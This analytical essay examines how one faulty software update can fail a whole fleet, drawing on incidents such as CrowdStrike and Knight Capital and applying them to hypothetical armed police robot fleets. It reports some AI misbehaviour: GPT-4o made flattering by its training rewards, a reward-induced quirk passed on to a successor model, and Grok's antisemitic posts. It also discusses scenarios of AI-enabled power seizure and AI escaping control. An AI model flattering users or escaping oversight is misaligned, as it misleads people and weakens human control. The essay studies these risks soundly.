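OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. By then it had started training the next model, GPT-5.5, on data that contained many examples with goblins. The new model mentioned goblins even more often, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress the mentions in Codex, its programming agent. A security force that trained each new model on its robots' past decisions could pass on a faulty threshold in the same way. To undo the fault, the force would need a model from before the threshold shifted and records that the shift had not affected.

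## What the cases share and where they differ

A flattering chatbot and a crashed check-in computer have little in common except that, in both cases, a single change affected many conversations or machines before its maker understood the effect. The table includes the 15 cases in which a change certainly or probably set off the failure. It omits the Wuhan taxis, the F-22s and the drifting Navy boats because nobody has publicly tied them to an update.

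An empty cell means no public source gives a figure. A stopped machine generally does harm until it works again, so for most stop failures the recovery time is also the exposure time.

| Case | What was changed | Share or number affected | Time to spread | Exposure time | Time to full recovery | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS receivers, 2010 | Ground-station software | About 1 percent | | | Over 4 months | Stop |
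| McAfee, 2010 | Virus signatures | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of computers | | | | Wrong action, then stop |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Trading code | 1 of 8 servers, then all 8 | Several days | 45 minutes | | Wrong action |
| Dutch ankle bands, May 2019 | Monitoring system | All of about 725 at worst | | | About 25 hours in five interruptions | Stop |
| Tesla, 2021 | Driver-assistance software | All 11,728 test cars | | Hours, to the first stopgap | Within 20 days | Wrong action |
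| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Detection rules | 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes | | About 10 days, to 99 percent | Stop |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Training rewards | | | About 5 days | About 5 days | Wrong action |
| Volvo, 2025 | Software to repair a camera | 11,469 cars, about 3 percent of the camera recall | | At least 9 weeks | | Stop (brakes) |
| Grok, July 2025 | Written instructions | | | About 16 hours | | Wrong action |
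| Starlink in Ukraine, July 2025 | Ground computers (reported) | The entire front | | | About 2.5 hours | Stop |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Prediction software | All 3,067 taxis | About 4 weeks | About 2 months | | Wrong action |
| Jeep, 2025 | Infotainment and telematics | 24,238 cars in the US | | Within a week | | Stop |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Database permissions | | 23 minutes to first errors | About 3 hours | About 5 hours 40 minutes | Both |
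| Claude Code, March 2026 | Handling of old reasoning | Sessions idle for over an hour | | 15 days | 15 days | Wrong action |
| Microsoft Defender, April 2026 | Virus signatures | | | Up to 4 days | | Wrong action |

The column for time to spread has the most missing entries. Makers often publish how long a failure lasted but rarely how fast the update spread, so planners have little evidence for estimating how quickly someone would have to stop a bad one.

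### Faults that waited for a trigger

At least six of the 15 faults had no effect until particular conditions arose. CrowdStrike's needed a specific value in one field, Knight's needed an order with the old flag, and the GPS receivers' apparently needed a new message format. Volvo's appeared after a long coast downhill, Tesla's after a spell in sleep mode, and Claude Code's after an idle hour. The F-22s' fault, which involved no update, appeared when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line.

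In ordinary outages, by contrast, trouble usually seems to come soon after the change. *Linking Software Changes to Incident Reports* (Bunschoten, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, sorted 258 of Google's public incident reports. Trouble came soon after the change in 43 of 53 code defects and 33 of 44 configuration errors, so at most 21 of the 97, or 22 percent, could have lain dormant. This figure is rough because a program assigned most of the labels, often from hints such as a mention of a quick rollback.

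A fault that appears immediately tends to halt an update at the test site or in the first stage of a rollout, while one that stays dormant can pass every stage and reach the whole fleet. Dormant faults are therefore probably more common among famous accidents than among faulty updates in general.

Some bad changes also do no visible harm until something else breaks. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research, cites a study by He and colleagues of 256 incidents from four online systems. Nearly 38 percent of the faulty changes made the system less able to tolerate a later fault. Monitoring in the hours after a change usually misses this. A patrol robot whose update had disabled its backup radio would pass every daily check until the main radio failed.

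### Tests that shared the mistake

The reasons the tests missed these faults are more informative than the fact that they did, since any fault that reaches customers has passed whatever tests the maker ran. CrowdStrike's validator and OpenAI's user trial are the clearest cases of a test that repeated the designer's mistake. McAfee and the Air Force had a simpler problem, since their test equipment did not match what their users had.

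Cloud companies have made both kinds of error. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2014 outage at Microsoft's Azure in which staff had tested a setting on servers for one kind of storage and an operator then switched it on for another. Google Calendar had an outage after tests that did not follow the same path as real use. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* reports that its engineers were "pretty sure" a change to YouTube's settings was harmless, but the change disabled YouTube for 13 minutes.

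One remedy is to compare machines that have the update with similar machines that don't. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this automatically during each rollout. Engineers don't have to predict the exact fault, but they do have to choose what to measure.

Meta's checks have weaknesses that a security force could easily share. The smallest test groups are sometimes too small to reveal a problem, and checks go out of date as the software around them changes. Most teams also never altered the default check that came with a new service, so it became the most common one in use. If that check missed a type of problem, much of the company would miss it too.

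### Why most failures were partial

Most of the updates harmed only part of the fleet, usually because the machines differed in ways that nobody had planned as a safeguard. The GPS fault affected two models of receiver, and the Volvo fault affected mostly the newest cars. Datadog's *2023-03-08 Incident* (2023) describes a similar pattern after an automatic update to the monitoring company's servers. More than 90 percent of the servers ran the vulnerable version of the operating system, but some of those were unharmed because they had not yet downloaded the new file when the daily upgrade ran.

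The exceptions, which include Waymo's taxis, Tesla's test cars and the Dutch ankle bands, are more worrying for a security force. These fleets either ran the same software throughout or depended on one central system. An army that buys a single type of robot to simplify training and spare parts would be more like these fleets than like the mixed stock of GPS receivers.

Spare machines don't protect against a software bug if they run the same software. Gunawi and colleagues found outages in which one bug disabled both the main equipment and its backup, including a memory error present in primary and secondary network devices.

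Distance between machines may not stop them from failing together either. Cloud companies divide their data centres into regions so that one can fail without the others. But in failure reports from Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud, configuration errors caused a large majority of the outages that hit several regions at once (*Cloud Uptime Archive*, 2025). Outages confined to one region had a wider mix of leading causes, such as heavy load and failing machines.

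### Why withdrawing the update was often not enough

Recovery depended on whether a damaged machine could still receive and run a correction. CrowdStrike's bad file was available for 78 minutes, but the fleet took nearly 200 times as long to return almost to normal. McAfee's customers had a similar problem, because the damaged computers had lost the network connection they needed to download the repair. OpenAI and Anthropic had an easier task, since most of the faulty software ran on servers they controlled or on machines that could still download a new version.

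Even a central service can recover slowly. On October 19, 2025, an internal directory at Amazon Web Services lost the entry for a major database in Virginia. The IETF slides *Cloud outages fast and slow* show that engineers had restored the directory by 2:25 the next morning, less than three hours after the failure began. Errors in a server rental service continued until 1:50 that afternoon.

A service that has just been restored can also fail again when everyone tries to reconnect. Gunawi and colleagues mention one that went down a second time when millions of users came back. The same could happen if 1,000 patrol robots requested maps and orders from headquarters at once, so an operator might have to restart them in groups.

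The kind of fault also seems to affect repair time. In Bunschoten's sample, incompatible software versions took an average of 69.8 hours to repair and code defects took 54 hours. The other categories averaged between 13 and 20 hours. A few very long incidents may have distorted these averages, since one lasted more than 1,000 hours.

### Were the largest cases mostly stop failures?

Six of the 15 cases were stop failures, seven were wrong-action failures and two were both. Among physical machines, the stop failures affected far more machines. CrowdStrike's failure alone disabled 8.5 million computers, and McAfee's faulty scanner also left computers unusable. The pattern does not hold if online services are included, because ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when it began producing flattering responses.

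Most failures in published statistics seem to be stop failures, but both samples cited here were built to find outages. Gunawi and colleagues searched the news for that word, and 59 percent of the impacts in their sample were full outages, while only 3 percent were lost or out-of-date data. European regulators had agreed to focus mainly on outages. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*, a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency (Naydenov, Carvalho and Taurins, 2025), lists 178 service outages among the 188 major telecom incidents reported in the European Union for that year.

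Records that cover more than outages show other kinds of failure. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that 14.5 percent involved invalid output from a model. About half involved poor performance, and the rest were failures to deploy a model. People, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3 percent of the incidents, compared with 13.7 percent in Microsoft's other services. If monitors often miss problems in AI services, some failures in which a system took the wrong action have probably gone unrecorded.

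Makers can look for both kinds. In its staged rollouts, CrowdStrike now watches for a surge of false detections as well as for crashes.

### How these accidents came to be known

The public mostly hears about faulty updates that got through. At Meta, every change to code or settings must pass automatic checks, which prevent "a significant number" of serious incidents each year, according to KL and colleagues, who give no count. The blocked updates would be the best evidence of how often a maker catches its own mistakes, but almost nothing about them is public.

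Among the failures that do reach users, those at well-known companies and at companies that disclose their failures are overrepresented. Gunawi and colleagues' study counted an average of 23 outages a year at one social network, far more than at most of the other services, largely because the company issued press releases about them. A more secretive company with just as many outages would have looked far more reliable.

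The Uptime Institute, which advises on and certifies data centres, has the same difficulty. Its *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) counts 122 publicly reported outages in 2025 and warns that such reports favour large services with many users. The institute also runs a confidential database of incidents shared by members, but many of these are near misses, which it leaves out of its published analysis.

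The 15 cases are also biased toward failures that became public. Car faults and Knight's accident are well documented because regulators publish records of them, while any failure that an armed force kept secret is missing.

Looking only at failures also makes it hard to identify their causes. CrowdStrike sent its file to everyone at once, but other makers have sent updates that way without causing a failure. To learn how much a staged rollout reduces the risk, researchers would have to compare similar updates sent with and without one, including the thousands that worked. Designers can use the 15 cases to see which kinds of failure are possible, but not to estimate how common each kind is.

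### How many outages begin with a change

Changes triggered most of the outages covered by Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of internal reviews of outages from 2010 to 2017. New software versions triggered 37 percent and configuration updates 31 percent, while hardware triggered only 2 percent.

Gunawi and colleagues used news reports and companies' public explanations to study 597 outages at 32 internet services from 2009 to 2015. Only 242 had a known cause. Upgrades played a part in 54 of these and configuration problems in 34, with seven outages in both groups, for a total of 81, or about a third of the outages with a known cause. Some of the upgrades were to hardware, and not every wrong setting was a recent change.

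The European telecom figures include causes that Google's engineers rarely face, such as storms and severed cables. Faulty software changes accounted for only 14 percent of the incidents in 2024 but about 30 percent of the user hours lost (515 million of 1,743 million). Each of these incidents caused an average loss of about 20 million user hours, compared with 8 million for a cut cable. A few very large incidents can dominate a single year, though, and the total number of hours lost in 2023 was more than twice as high.

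In the most recent survey, from early 2026, the Uptime Institute asked people at organisations that had suffered major outages to name up to three of the most common causes.

| Source | Sample | Changes or configuration to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Thousands of internal reviews, 2010–2017 | 68 percent of outages |
| Gunawi and colleagues | 242 public outages with a known cause, 2009–2015 | About a third |
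| Naydenov and colleagues | 188 major telecom incidents, 2024 | 14 percent of incidents, 30 percent of user hours |
| Donnellan and colleagues | 122 respondents with major network outages, 2026 | Named by 41 percent |
| Donnellan and colleagues | 74 respondents with major system or software outages, 2026 | Named by 51 percent |

The 41 percent for networks was down nine percentage points from a year earlier. For systems and software, faults in the programs themselves narrowly overtook configuration and change management. Changes remain a leading cause of outages, but outages at a given site have become less common. Donnellan and colleagues report that half of data-centre operators had an outage with some impact in the three years to 2025, down from 74 percent in the 2020 survey.

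These percentages also depend on how often other things fail, so they don't rank the organisations by how carefully they update. Google presumably has so many spare machines that broken hardware rarely interrupts a service, so changes cause a larger share of its outages. A telecom company with worse software could report a lower share because its cables are more exposed.

### What a rate per update would require

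A commander deciding whether to approve an update would want to know how likely it is to cause a fleet-wide failure. The studies instead give the share of outages that began with a change. Suppose two operators each have 20 outages a year, 14 of them caused by changes. If one operator makes 10,000 changes a year and the other makes 100, the share of changes that cause an outage is 0.14 percent for the first and 14 percent for the second.

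Incident records usually leave out the number of updates. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) contains 950 incident reports from five cloud systems and gives 911 root causes, but readers can't calculate a failure rate from them without a count of the changes that worked.

Two of the earlier cases allow a rough estimate of how often updates fail. McAfee numbered its definition files, and the faulty files 4715 and 5958 were 1,243 apart. If McAfee skipped no numbers and no file in between was as bad, that is about one bad file in 1,200. Cloudflare produces its bot file every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year, so one bad episode in a year would give a far lower rate per file. But the Cloudflare files were routine copies, and the real mistake was one change to a database, so the estimate depends heavily on what counts as an update.

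A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a number of similar, independent updates all succeed, the upper limit on the failure rate, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is about three divided by that number. A force would need roughly 3,000 successful updates in a row to show that fewer than one in 1,000 fails. At one new AI model every 30 days, that would take almost 250 years. This shortcut overstates the limit when there are very few updates, but an exact calculation shows that CrowdStrike's four successful deployments before July 2024 were still compatible with a failure rate of up to 53 percent.

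An operator can learn faster by counting the faults it catches. It would have to log every update, how many machines received it, any fault, the stage at which someone noticed the fault, and the harm done. It could then plant known faults in test updates to see how many its checks miss. If the checks caught 95 of 100 planted faults and 19 real ones in 1,000 updates, the operator could estimate that there were 20 real faults and one escaped.

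That estimate would probably be too low, because engineers can plant only the faults they think of, and the accidents at CrowdStrike and Knight came from conditions nobody had thought to test.

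## How much harm one faulty update could do across an armed fleet

The number of machines that would fail together depends on how closely their failures are linked. An operator could not work out that number just from knowing exactly how often its updates fail.

### Ten failures on average, or ten thousand at once

Suppose a force has 10,000 robots, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of failing after an update. The expected number of failures is 10. If the robots fail independently, the actual number will usually be within about 3 of that. If one shared fault causes every failure, one update in 1,000 will, on average, disable all 10,000 robots, and the rest will do no damage.

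The usual measure of this spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. It is about 3 for the independent faults and about 316 for the fully shared one. Its square, the variance, is:

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here N is the number of robots, p is the chance that any one of them fails, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the failures of any two robots. ρ is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent failures, and the part inside corrects it for shared causes. It includes N − 1 because each robot can fail together with any of the 9,999 others.

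| Correlation (ρ) | Expected failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 |

A correlation of only 0.01 makes the standard deviation ten times as large. With this correlation, if one particular robot has failed, the chance that any other has failed rises from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent. A technician who finds that robot should therefore expect about 110 more failures across the fleet, rather than 10.

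Nobody could discover such a weak correlation between two robots' failures by watching the pair, because only about 11 updates in a million would make both fail, compared with one in a million if their failures were independent.

The standard deviation also doesn't show a commander how likely an update is to disable the whole force. Imagine two forces of 10,000 robots, both with an average of 10 failures per update and a standard deviation of about 32. In the first, one update in 100,000 disables every robot, and the others cause only scattered failures. In the second, some updates are worse than others. Under a common statistical model of that variation, about 63 percent of updates disable no robots, one in 40 disables more than 100, and fewer than one in a million disables more than 1,000, so only the first force has a realistic chance of losing every robot at once.

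### From faulty robots to wrongful acts

For a wrong-action failure, the number of broken robots matters less than what they do before somebody stops them. A simple estimate is:

Wrongful acts = affected robots × wrongful acts per robot per hour × hours of exposure

Suppose a faulty update affects 5,000 robots, and each one wrongly uses force once every ten hours. Both numbers are invented because no armed fleet has failed in this way. The exposure times come from real accidents.

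| Time | Where it comes from | Wrongful acts |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | Knight Capital's runaway trading | 375 |
| 78 minutes | CrowdStrike's faulty file on release | 650 |
| 16 hours | Grok's antisemitic posts | 8,000 |

CrowdStrike offered the file for 78 minutes, but a force might act on such a file for a shorter or longer time. If the robots received it at a steady rate over those 78 minutes and all stopped acting on it when the maker withdrew it, their average exposure would be 39 minutes and the total would be 325, not 650. If they kept using it for hours afterwards, the total would be far above 650.

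A few robots that miss the order to stop can also add a lot of harm. Suppose headquarters halts 95 percent of the 5,000 robots after 45 minutes, but the other 250 are out of contact and continue until their batteries run out after eight hours. The 4,750 commit about 356 wrongful acts, and the 250 commit 200, more than a third of the total.

Batteries and ammunition can limit the total. With eight-hour batteries, the 16-hour case would produce 4,000 wrongful acts instead of 8,000. If each robot carried 20 rounds and used one per act, its ammunition would last 200 hours at this rate, so it would not reduce the total.

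At one shot every ten seconds, though, the robots would run out of ammunition in a little over three minutes, so a stop order after 45 minutes would save nobody. A better stop button helps most when a fault causes occasional errors. To limit the harm from rapid fire, a commander has to restrict beforehand how many robots receive the update or how much ammunition they carry.

Scharre compares how much harm the same targeting fault could do in different radar-hunting weapons. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes and can search only a small area. An Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but it destroys itself when it attacks, so it can hit at most one wrong target. A hypothetical autonomous drone carrying several missiles could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and hit more than one. If all 100 weapons in a fleet had the fault, Harpies could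 hit at most 100 wrong targets, while drones with four missiles each could hit up to 400.

A count of wrongful acts understates the harm. Scharre cites John Borrie, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, for the point that a weapon that doesn't respond to commands can cause serious trouble without firing. He compares it to a "mad guard dog" because troops may have to avoid the whole area, as they would a minefield. A robot that fires only once every ten hours could keep people off a street all day.

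### A shock that a larger fleet cannot dilute

Insurers and banks manage independent losses by pooling many of them, so that good and bad luck roughly cancel out. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) examines why pooling fails for AI agents built on the same model. Both researchers work in the US Federal Reserve System, though they present the paper as preliminary and the views as their own. The paper is about finance, but the same mathematics applies to any fleet.

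The paper attributes part of each agent's harm to a common shock, which affects either the whole fleet or none of it, and the rest to the agent's own independent faults. It then calculates the average harm per agent in the worst few percent of cases, a measure that banks call expected shortfall.

In their main numerical example, the shock has a 3 percent chance of occurring and adds 1 unit of harm per agent, while independent faults add 0.15 on average. The expected harm is therefore 0.18 per agent. In a very large fleet, harm averages 0.75 per agent across the worst 5 percent of cases, because the shock occurs in three fifths of them. The shock makes this worst-case average level off as the fleet grows, instead of falling towards 0.15. In a simulated fleet of 2,048 agents, it was 0.759.

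Since 0.75 is an average per agent, doubling the fleet doubles the total harm in those bad cases. The formula for the standard deviation has the same consequence. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the share that fails stays at about 0.3 percent when a force grows from 10,000 robots to a million. If failures were independent, the same increase would divide it by ten.

The theorem assumes that the average agent's exposure to the shock stays the same as the fleet grows. An army that buys more of the same robot fits that assumption, but one that adds different models may not. The 2010 GPS fault affected only about 1 percent of American military receivers. If the average exposure in the example were 1 percent of its original level, the shock would add 0.006 to the worst-case average instead of 0.6.

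Nagaraj and Lee treat an accidental bad update as a common shock of this kind, so their theorem applies to it directly. They assume that the fault strikes the whole fleet and that its timing doesn't depend on how the operator designed the fleet. They model attacks separately because an attacker would study the design first. A fault triggered by the clock fits these assumptions well, but Tesla's 2021 update fits less well because few owners reported trouble.

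The probability of the shock is also very hard to estimate because, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, an operator may have had only one fleet-wide failure, or none. They chose their numbers to illustrate the theory, so the 0.75 is not an estimate for a real fleet.

### Can detection replace prevention?

Nagaraj and Lee argue that no amount of monitoring can substitute for prevention when a harm is irreversible. They use "prevention" to mean making a dangerous action impossible before the system goes into use. Their example is a trading desk whose gateway rejects any order above a fixed size. A monitor that detects an oversized trade afterwards can't cancel it.

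The irreversible act is assumed to take no time, so a monitor cannot react between its start and its completion. The operator is also assumed to be unable to change how often such acts occur while the system is running. If they occur at a constant rate Λ (lambda), the chance of at least one during a period of length T is 1 − e^(−ΛT).

Suppose a force averages one wrongful killing per 1,000 hours of operation. The chance of at least one such killing in 100 hours is about 9.5 percent, no matter how many monitors the force installs. If designers made half of the dangerous actions impossible, the chance would fall to about 4.9 percent.

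The paper also offers a test designers can apply before building anything. In one example, a catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and has a probability of about 0.6 percent, so the average loss in the worst 1 percent of cases is at least about $30,000. If the operator can tolerate an average of only $2,500 in those cases, better monitoring cannot make the system acceptable, and designers need to prevent the catastrophe.

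This argument is convincing for a single shot, because monitoring cannot undo it. It is much weaker for a fleet that commits many separate wrongful acts. If headquarters noticed the first few and halted all 5,000 robots after five minutes, there would be about 42 wrongful acts instead of 375.

Operators also sometimes get a warning before any harm occurs. If staff at Knight had heeded the early e-mails about Power Peg, they could have disconnected the software before the market opened. Nagaraj and Lee's second assumption excludes this possibility.

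They say monitoring can help if an act takes some time to become irreversible, provided the operator can detect the problem and react within that time. They count a deliberate delay as prevention, because designers have to build it in. A compulsory five-second pause before each shot would qualify. It might let an attentive person notice that a target was a child, but it would be far too short for engineers to trace a software fault.

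In the model, limiting how many machines receive an update is also a form of prevention. Sending the update to a tenth of the fleet reduces the harm from the shared shock as much as making nine tenths of the dangerous action impossible. With the invented rates, a first stage of 50 robots would commit about four wrongful acts in 45 minutes, compared with 375 if all 5,000 received the update. But this does not help with a dormant fault that appears only after every robot has the update.

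A faulty update could remove a software limit on when a robot may fire, just as it could break any other function. A mechanical lock or an empty magazine is safer in this respect because no update can change it, but it also leaves the robot unable to shoot when it should.

### Would thousands of soldiers make the same mistake?

Scharre accepts that people also shoot the wrong targets, so comparing a robot force with perfect soldiers would be unfair. But he argues that human errors differ from a robot force's because thousands of people across a battlefield are extremely unlikely to make "precisely the same mistake in precisely the same way". He thinks this variety protects an army against mass failure.

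The Allied invasion of Sicily is a hard test of that claim. On the night of July 11, 1943, 144 American transport planes carried about 2,000 paratroopers towards a landing ground near Gela. *Airborne Reinforcement*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, describes how their own side shot at them.

Commanders had foreseen the danger. The Navy had guaranteed that its ships would hold their fire if the planes followed an agreed route. General George Patton ordered his commanders that morning to warn their units, especially the anti-aircraft gunners. General Matthew Ridgway, who led the paratroopers' division, visited six gun crews that afternoon and found that five had received the warning.

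Enemy planes had attacked all day, and a heavy raid ended just before the transports crossed the coast. The first paratroopers landed safely. Then a single machine gun opened fire, and within minutes every Allied anti-aircraft gun on the beachhead and offshore seemed to be firing. Twenty-three planes did not return and another 37 were badly damaged. The paratroopers suffered 229 casualties, including 81 dead.

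The gunners had no common software, but they had all spent the day under air attack and expected more bombers. Many also followed the same rule, and a crew that applied it correctly could still shoot down a friendly plane. Admiral Andrew Cunningham, who commanded the Allied naval forces, said afterwards that at night all ships fired at once on any aircraft that approached them, especially a low one, and that anything less would mean severe losses.

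The gunners also reacted to one another. Air Marshal Arthur Tedder, the Allied air commander, called anti-aircraft fire at night "infectious" and almost impossible to control. *Airborne Reinforcement* reports that each group of planes seemed to meet heavier fire than the one before.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that this kind of imitation can make harm rise and fall together across a group of any size, even if the agents share no model and no outside shock. It is enough that they copy one another more in a crisis than in normal times. Buying robots from ten different makers would therefore not fully protect an army if each robot treated another's gunfire as evidence of a threat. Dividing the robots into groups that do not react to one another would help. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, 16 separate groups remove about four fifths of the extra worst-case harm.

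Shared training can also mislead people. After the Patriot crews' friendly-fire accidents in Iraq, an Army investigation quoted by Scharre criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Such trust could weaken any plan to have people approve a robot's decisions. If operators rejected 80 percent of the wrongful acts in the 45-minute example, the total would fall from 375 to 75. If they had learned to trust the machine and rejected only 10 percent, about 340 would remain.

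These cases weaken Scharre's claim but don't refute it. Nobody counted the gunners who fired at Gela, so it isn't certain that there were thousands. They also didn't all act alike, but few groups of people would, so it is easy to defend a claim that people won't fail in "precisely the same way". An army can suffer a disaster even if its soldiers' mistakes are only partly correlated. If 10,000 soldiers' mistakes had a correlation of only 0.01, the number of mistakes would vary ten times as much as it would if they were independent. People are probably less likely than identical robots to all fail together, but more likely to fail in large groups than Scharre suggests.

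### What refusal and hesitation changed

Some ships' crews at Gela held their fire or stopped firing. The destroyer Jeffers did not fire on the transports, and *Airborne Reinforcement* attributes this to its gun crews' intensive training in recognising aircraft. The crew of another destroyer, the Beatty, fired on a plane that had crashed into the sea, realised after five seconds that it was American, and sent a boat for the survivors.

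On land, Colonel Reuben Tucker, who commanded the paratroopers, jumped through heavy fire and stopped the crews of five tanks from shooting at the planes. A chaplain, Delbert Kuehl, came under American fire after he landed. He shouted the password, but the soldiers fired more heavily, apparently because not every unit had the same one. He crawled around behind them, tapped one on the shoulder and asked what the man was doing. The shooting soon stopped.

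Each of these people saved lives, but none could stop the firing along the whole coast. Tucker had to deal with tanks near where he landed, and the crew of the Jeffers controlled only their own guns. The firing ended in less than an hour, but by then Tucker's force was completely disorganised.

Refusing an order can have equally limited effects. Three days later, in the Sicilian town of Canicattì, an American lieutenant colonel ordered soldiers to fire into a crowd of civilians looting a soap factory. Some refused. The officer then fired his own pistol, and six to eight people died. The refusals may have reduced the number of deaths, but they did not prevent the killing.

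The Patriot crews in Iraq could do more because each controlled a whole battery. After the first friendly aircraft was shot down, the Army kept the batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. But in the later F/A-18 accident, an operator responding to the false missile track switched a battery to "ready" without realising, or remembering, that it would then fire by itself. Scharre still argues that human control kept a few mistakes from becoming mass fratricide, and that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more aircraft.

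A single person's doubt matters most at a point that every warning or order has to pass. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He thought it made no sense for the Americans to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Petrov's decision kept the false alarm from reaching his superiors as a real one, though nobody knows what they would have done if it had.

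An automated force would have fewer people in either position. A robot would reject an absurd order only if its programmers had foreseen that kind of absurdity. They could, for instance, make every robot reject coordinates inside its own base, but the check would then have the same gaps in every robot. A person with Petrov's authority could still stop a bad update before release or halt the fleet afterwards, if they had time to think and a command that the robots would still obey.

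Copying also has an advantage. The Jeffers's crews had a skill that crews on most other ships evidently lacked, and the Navy could not teach it to every gunner overnight. A maker that developed equally good recognition software could install it on the whole fleet, so that every machine held its fire.

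## What a fleet-wide failure would mean for the people being policed

If every robot in a police force stopped on the same afternoon, people could hold a protest that the robots would otherwise have broken up. But someone calling for help against a violent former partner might get no answer.

A repressive government that relied on a single fleet of robots could lose all its enforcers at once, which would limit its power. The same failure would also endanger the public, whatever kind of government owned the robots.

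### Rulers who no longer need human enforcers

Governments have always depended on people to enforce their orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could slowly erode human influence, explains how this dependence restrains them. A government that treats its police and soldiers too badly, or does too much harm to the communities they come from, risks having those forces overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automation could weaken this check, and AI surveillance might let a state predict protests and shut them down before they put any pressure on it.

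*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an extreme version in which a dictator builds an army and police force of totally loyal drones and robots and uses them to suppress uprisings. It refers readers to a study by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on whether a small group could use AI to seize power. Duck of Minerva's *autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016) argues that leaders with such weapons could intimidate their supporters instead of buying their loyalty. The post also considers the objection that rulers need large institutions full of people who expect something in return. An automated force would need engineers to write, sign and send its updates, so its ruler would still depend on people, though far fewer of them.

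A loyal robot is of little use to a ruler if it has stopped working. No well-known work seems to argue that accidental failures would limit a dictator, but two writers make related arguments. In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari says that dictatorships are far more vulnerable than democracies to a takeover by an algorithm. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the press. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) argues that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as others to AI that escapes the control of law and government.

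Both are writing about AI that gains power. Of the two, Harari's reasoning applies better to software that breaks, because a ruler who runs everything from one centre has fewer independent institutions to fall back on if that centre fails.

Police forces today are not that automated. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarianism, cites reports on facial recognition vans in Britain and research on a predictive policing tool. Systems like these help officers decide whom to look for, but officers still make the arrests, so the government would still have its police if the software failed.

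### The chance of a failure on the right day

Suppose a fleet fails completely on two random days a year. The chance that it fails on a particular day is 2 in 365, or about 0.5 percent, so protesters who had chosen a date would be unwise to count on a failure. Even if they stayed on the streets for two weeks, the chance of at least one failure in that time would be only about 7 percent.

An opposition that could wait for a failure would have much better odds. If the fleet averaged two random failures a year, the chance of at least one in any given year would be about 86 percent. But the opposition's members would have to stay organised under surveillance for months, find out about the failure, and act before engineers repaired the fleet.

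The Dutch ankle-band failures of 2019 suggest that the people being policed may find it difficult to tell when a system has failed. In a letter to the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the minister reported no sign that any wearer knew about the failures in January and April. In May, a few wearers seemed to think their bands were malfunctioning, but only during the last of five interruptions.

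The single known act of sabotage that May could have been a coincidence. Wearers sabotaged their bands and absconded 103 times in 2018, or about twice a week. At that rate, any 25-hour period has roughly a one in four chance of including at least one case, whether or not the monitoring works.

A frozen robot is easier to notice than a silent ankle band. But someone who sees one frozen robot doesn't know whether the other 9,999 in the fleet have stopped too, and guessing wrong could be fatal.

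A failure may also end before people can act on it. The Starlink failure on the Ukrainian front lasted about two and a half hours, which is hardly enough time for news to spread and a crowd to gather. But CrowdStrike's customers needed about ten days to get almost all their computers working again, and repairing the military GPS receivers took more than four months. If the imaginary fleet's two failures lasted ten days each, the chance that a given day fell in one would rise to about 5.5 percent.

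These figures assume that a failure is independent of the uprising, which may be wrong. Many faults appear only in unusual conditions, and a revolt could bring huge crowds, smoke and overloaded networks that no test had included. Waymo's remote helpers, for instance, had coped with smaller power cuts but fell behind during one that affected many cars at once. Commanders might also rush out new software to deal with the protesters, but a cautious ruler could ban updates before an election or a sensitive anniversary. The chance of a failure during an uprising is probably higher than 0.5 percent, but there is no evidence from which to calculate it.

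### What a frightened ruler might do

The possibility of failure could restrain a ruler even while the fleet works perfectly. A dictator who knew about the CrowdStrike outage might keep a large human police force in reserve. Those officers could still refuse to shoot, so that older check on the government would survive.

A ruler would have cheaper options, though, such as buying a second fleet from a different maker or keeping a few thousand well-paid guards instead of 50,000 ordinary officers. The ruler could more easily choose such a small group from families with a stake in the regime, and the guards would have less reason to sympathise with the crowd.

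Governments might eventually also have civilian robots as a reserve. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from new AI capabilities. If a government could load policing software onto delivery or warehouse robots, it might quickly replace some of its lost enforcers. The replacements would probably be clumsy and unarmed, but might be enough to block a street.

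Even a well-timed failure would be a poor substitute for human refusal. The soldiers who refused to fire on civilians at Canicattì could still have obeyed lawful orders. A crashed robot stops breaking up protests, but it also stops protecting people from robbery.

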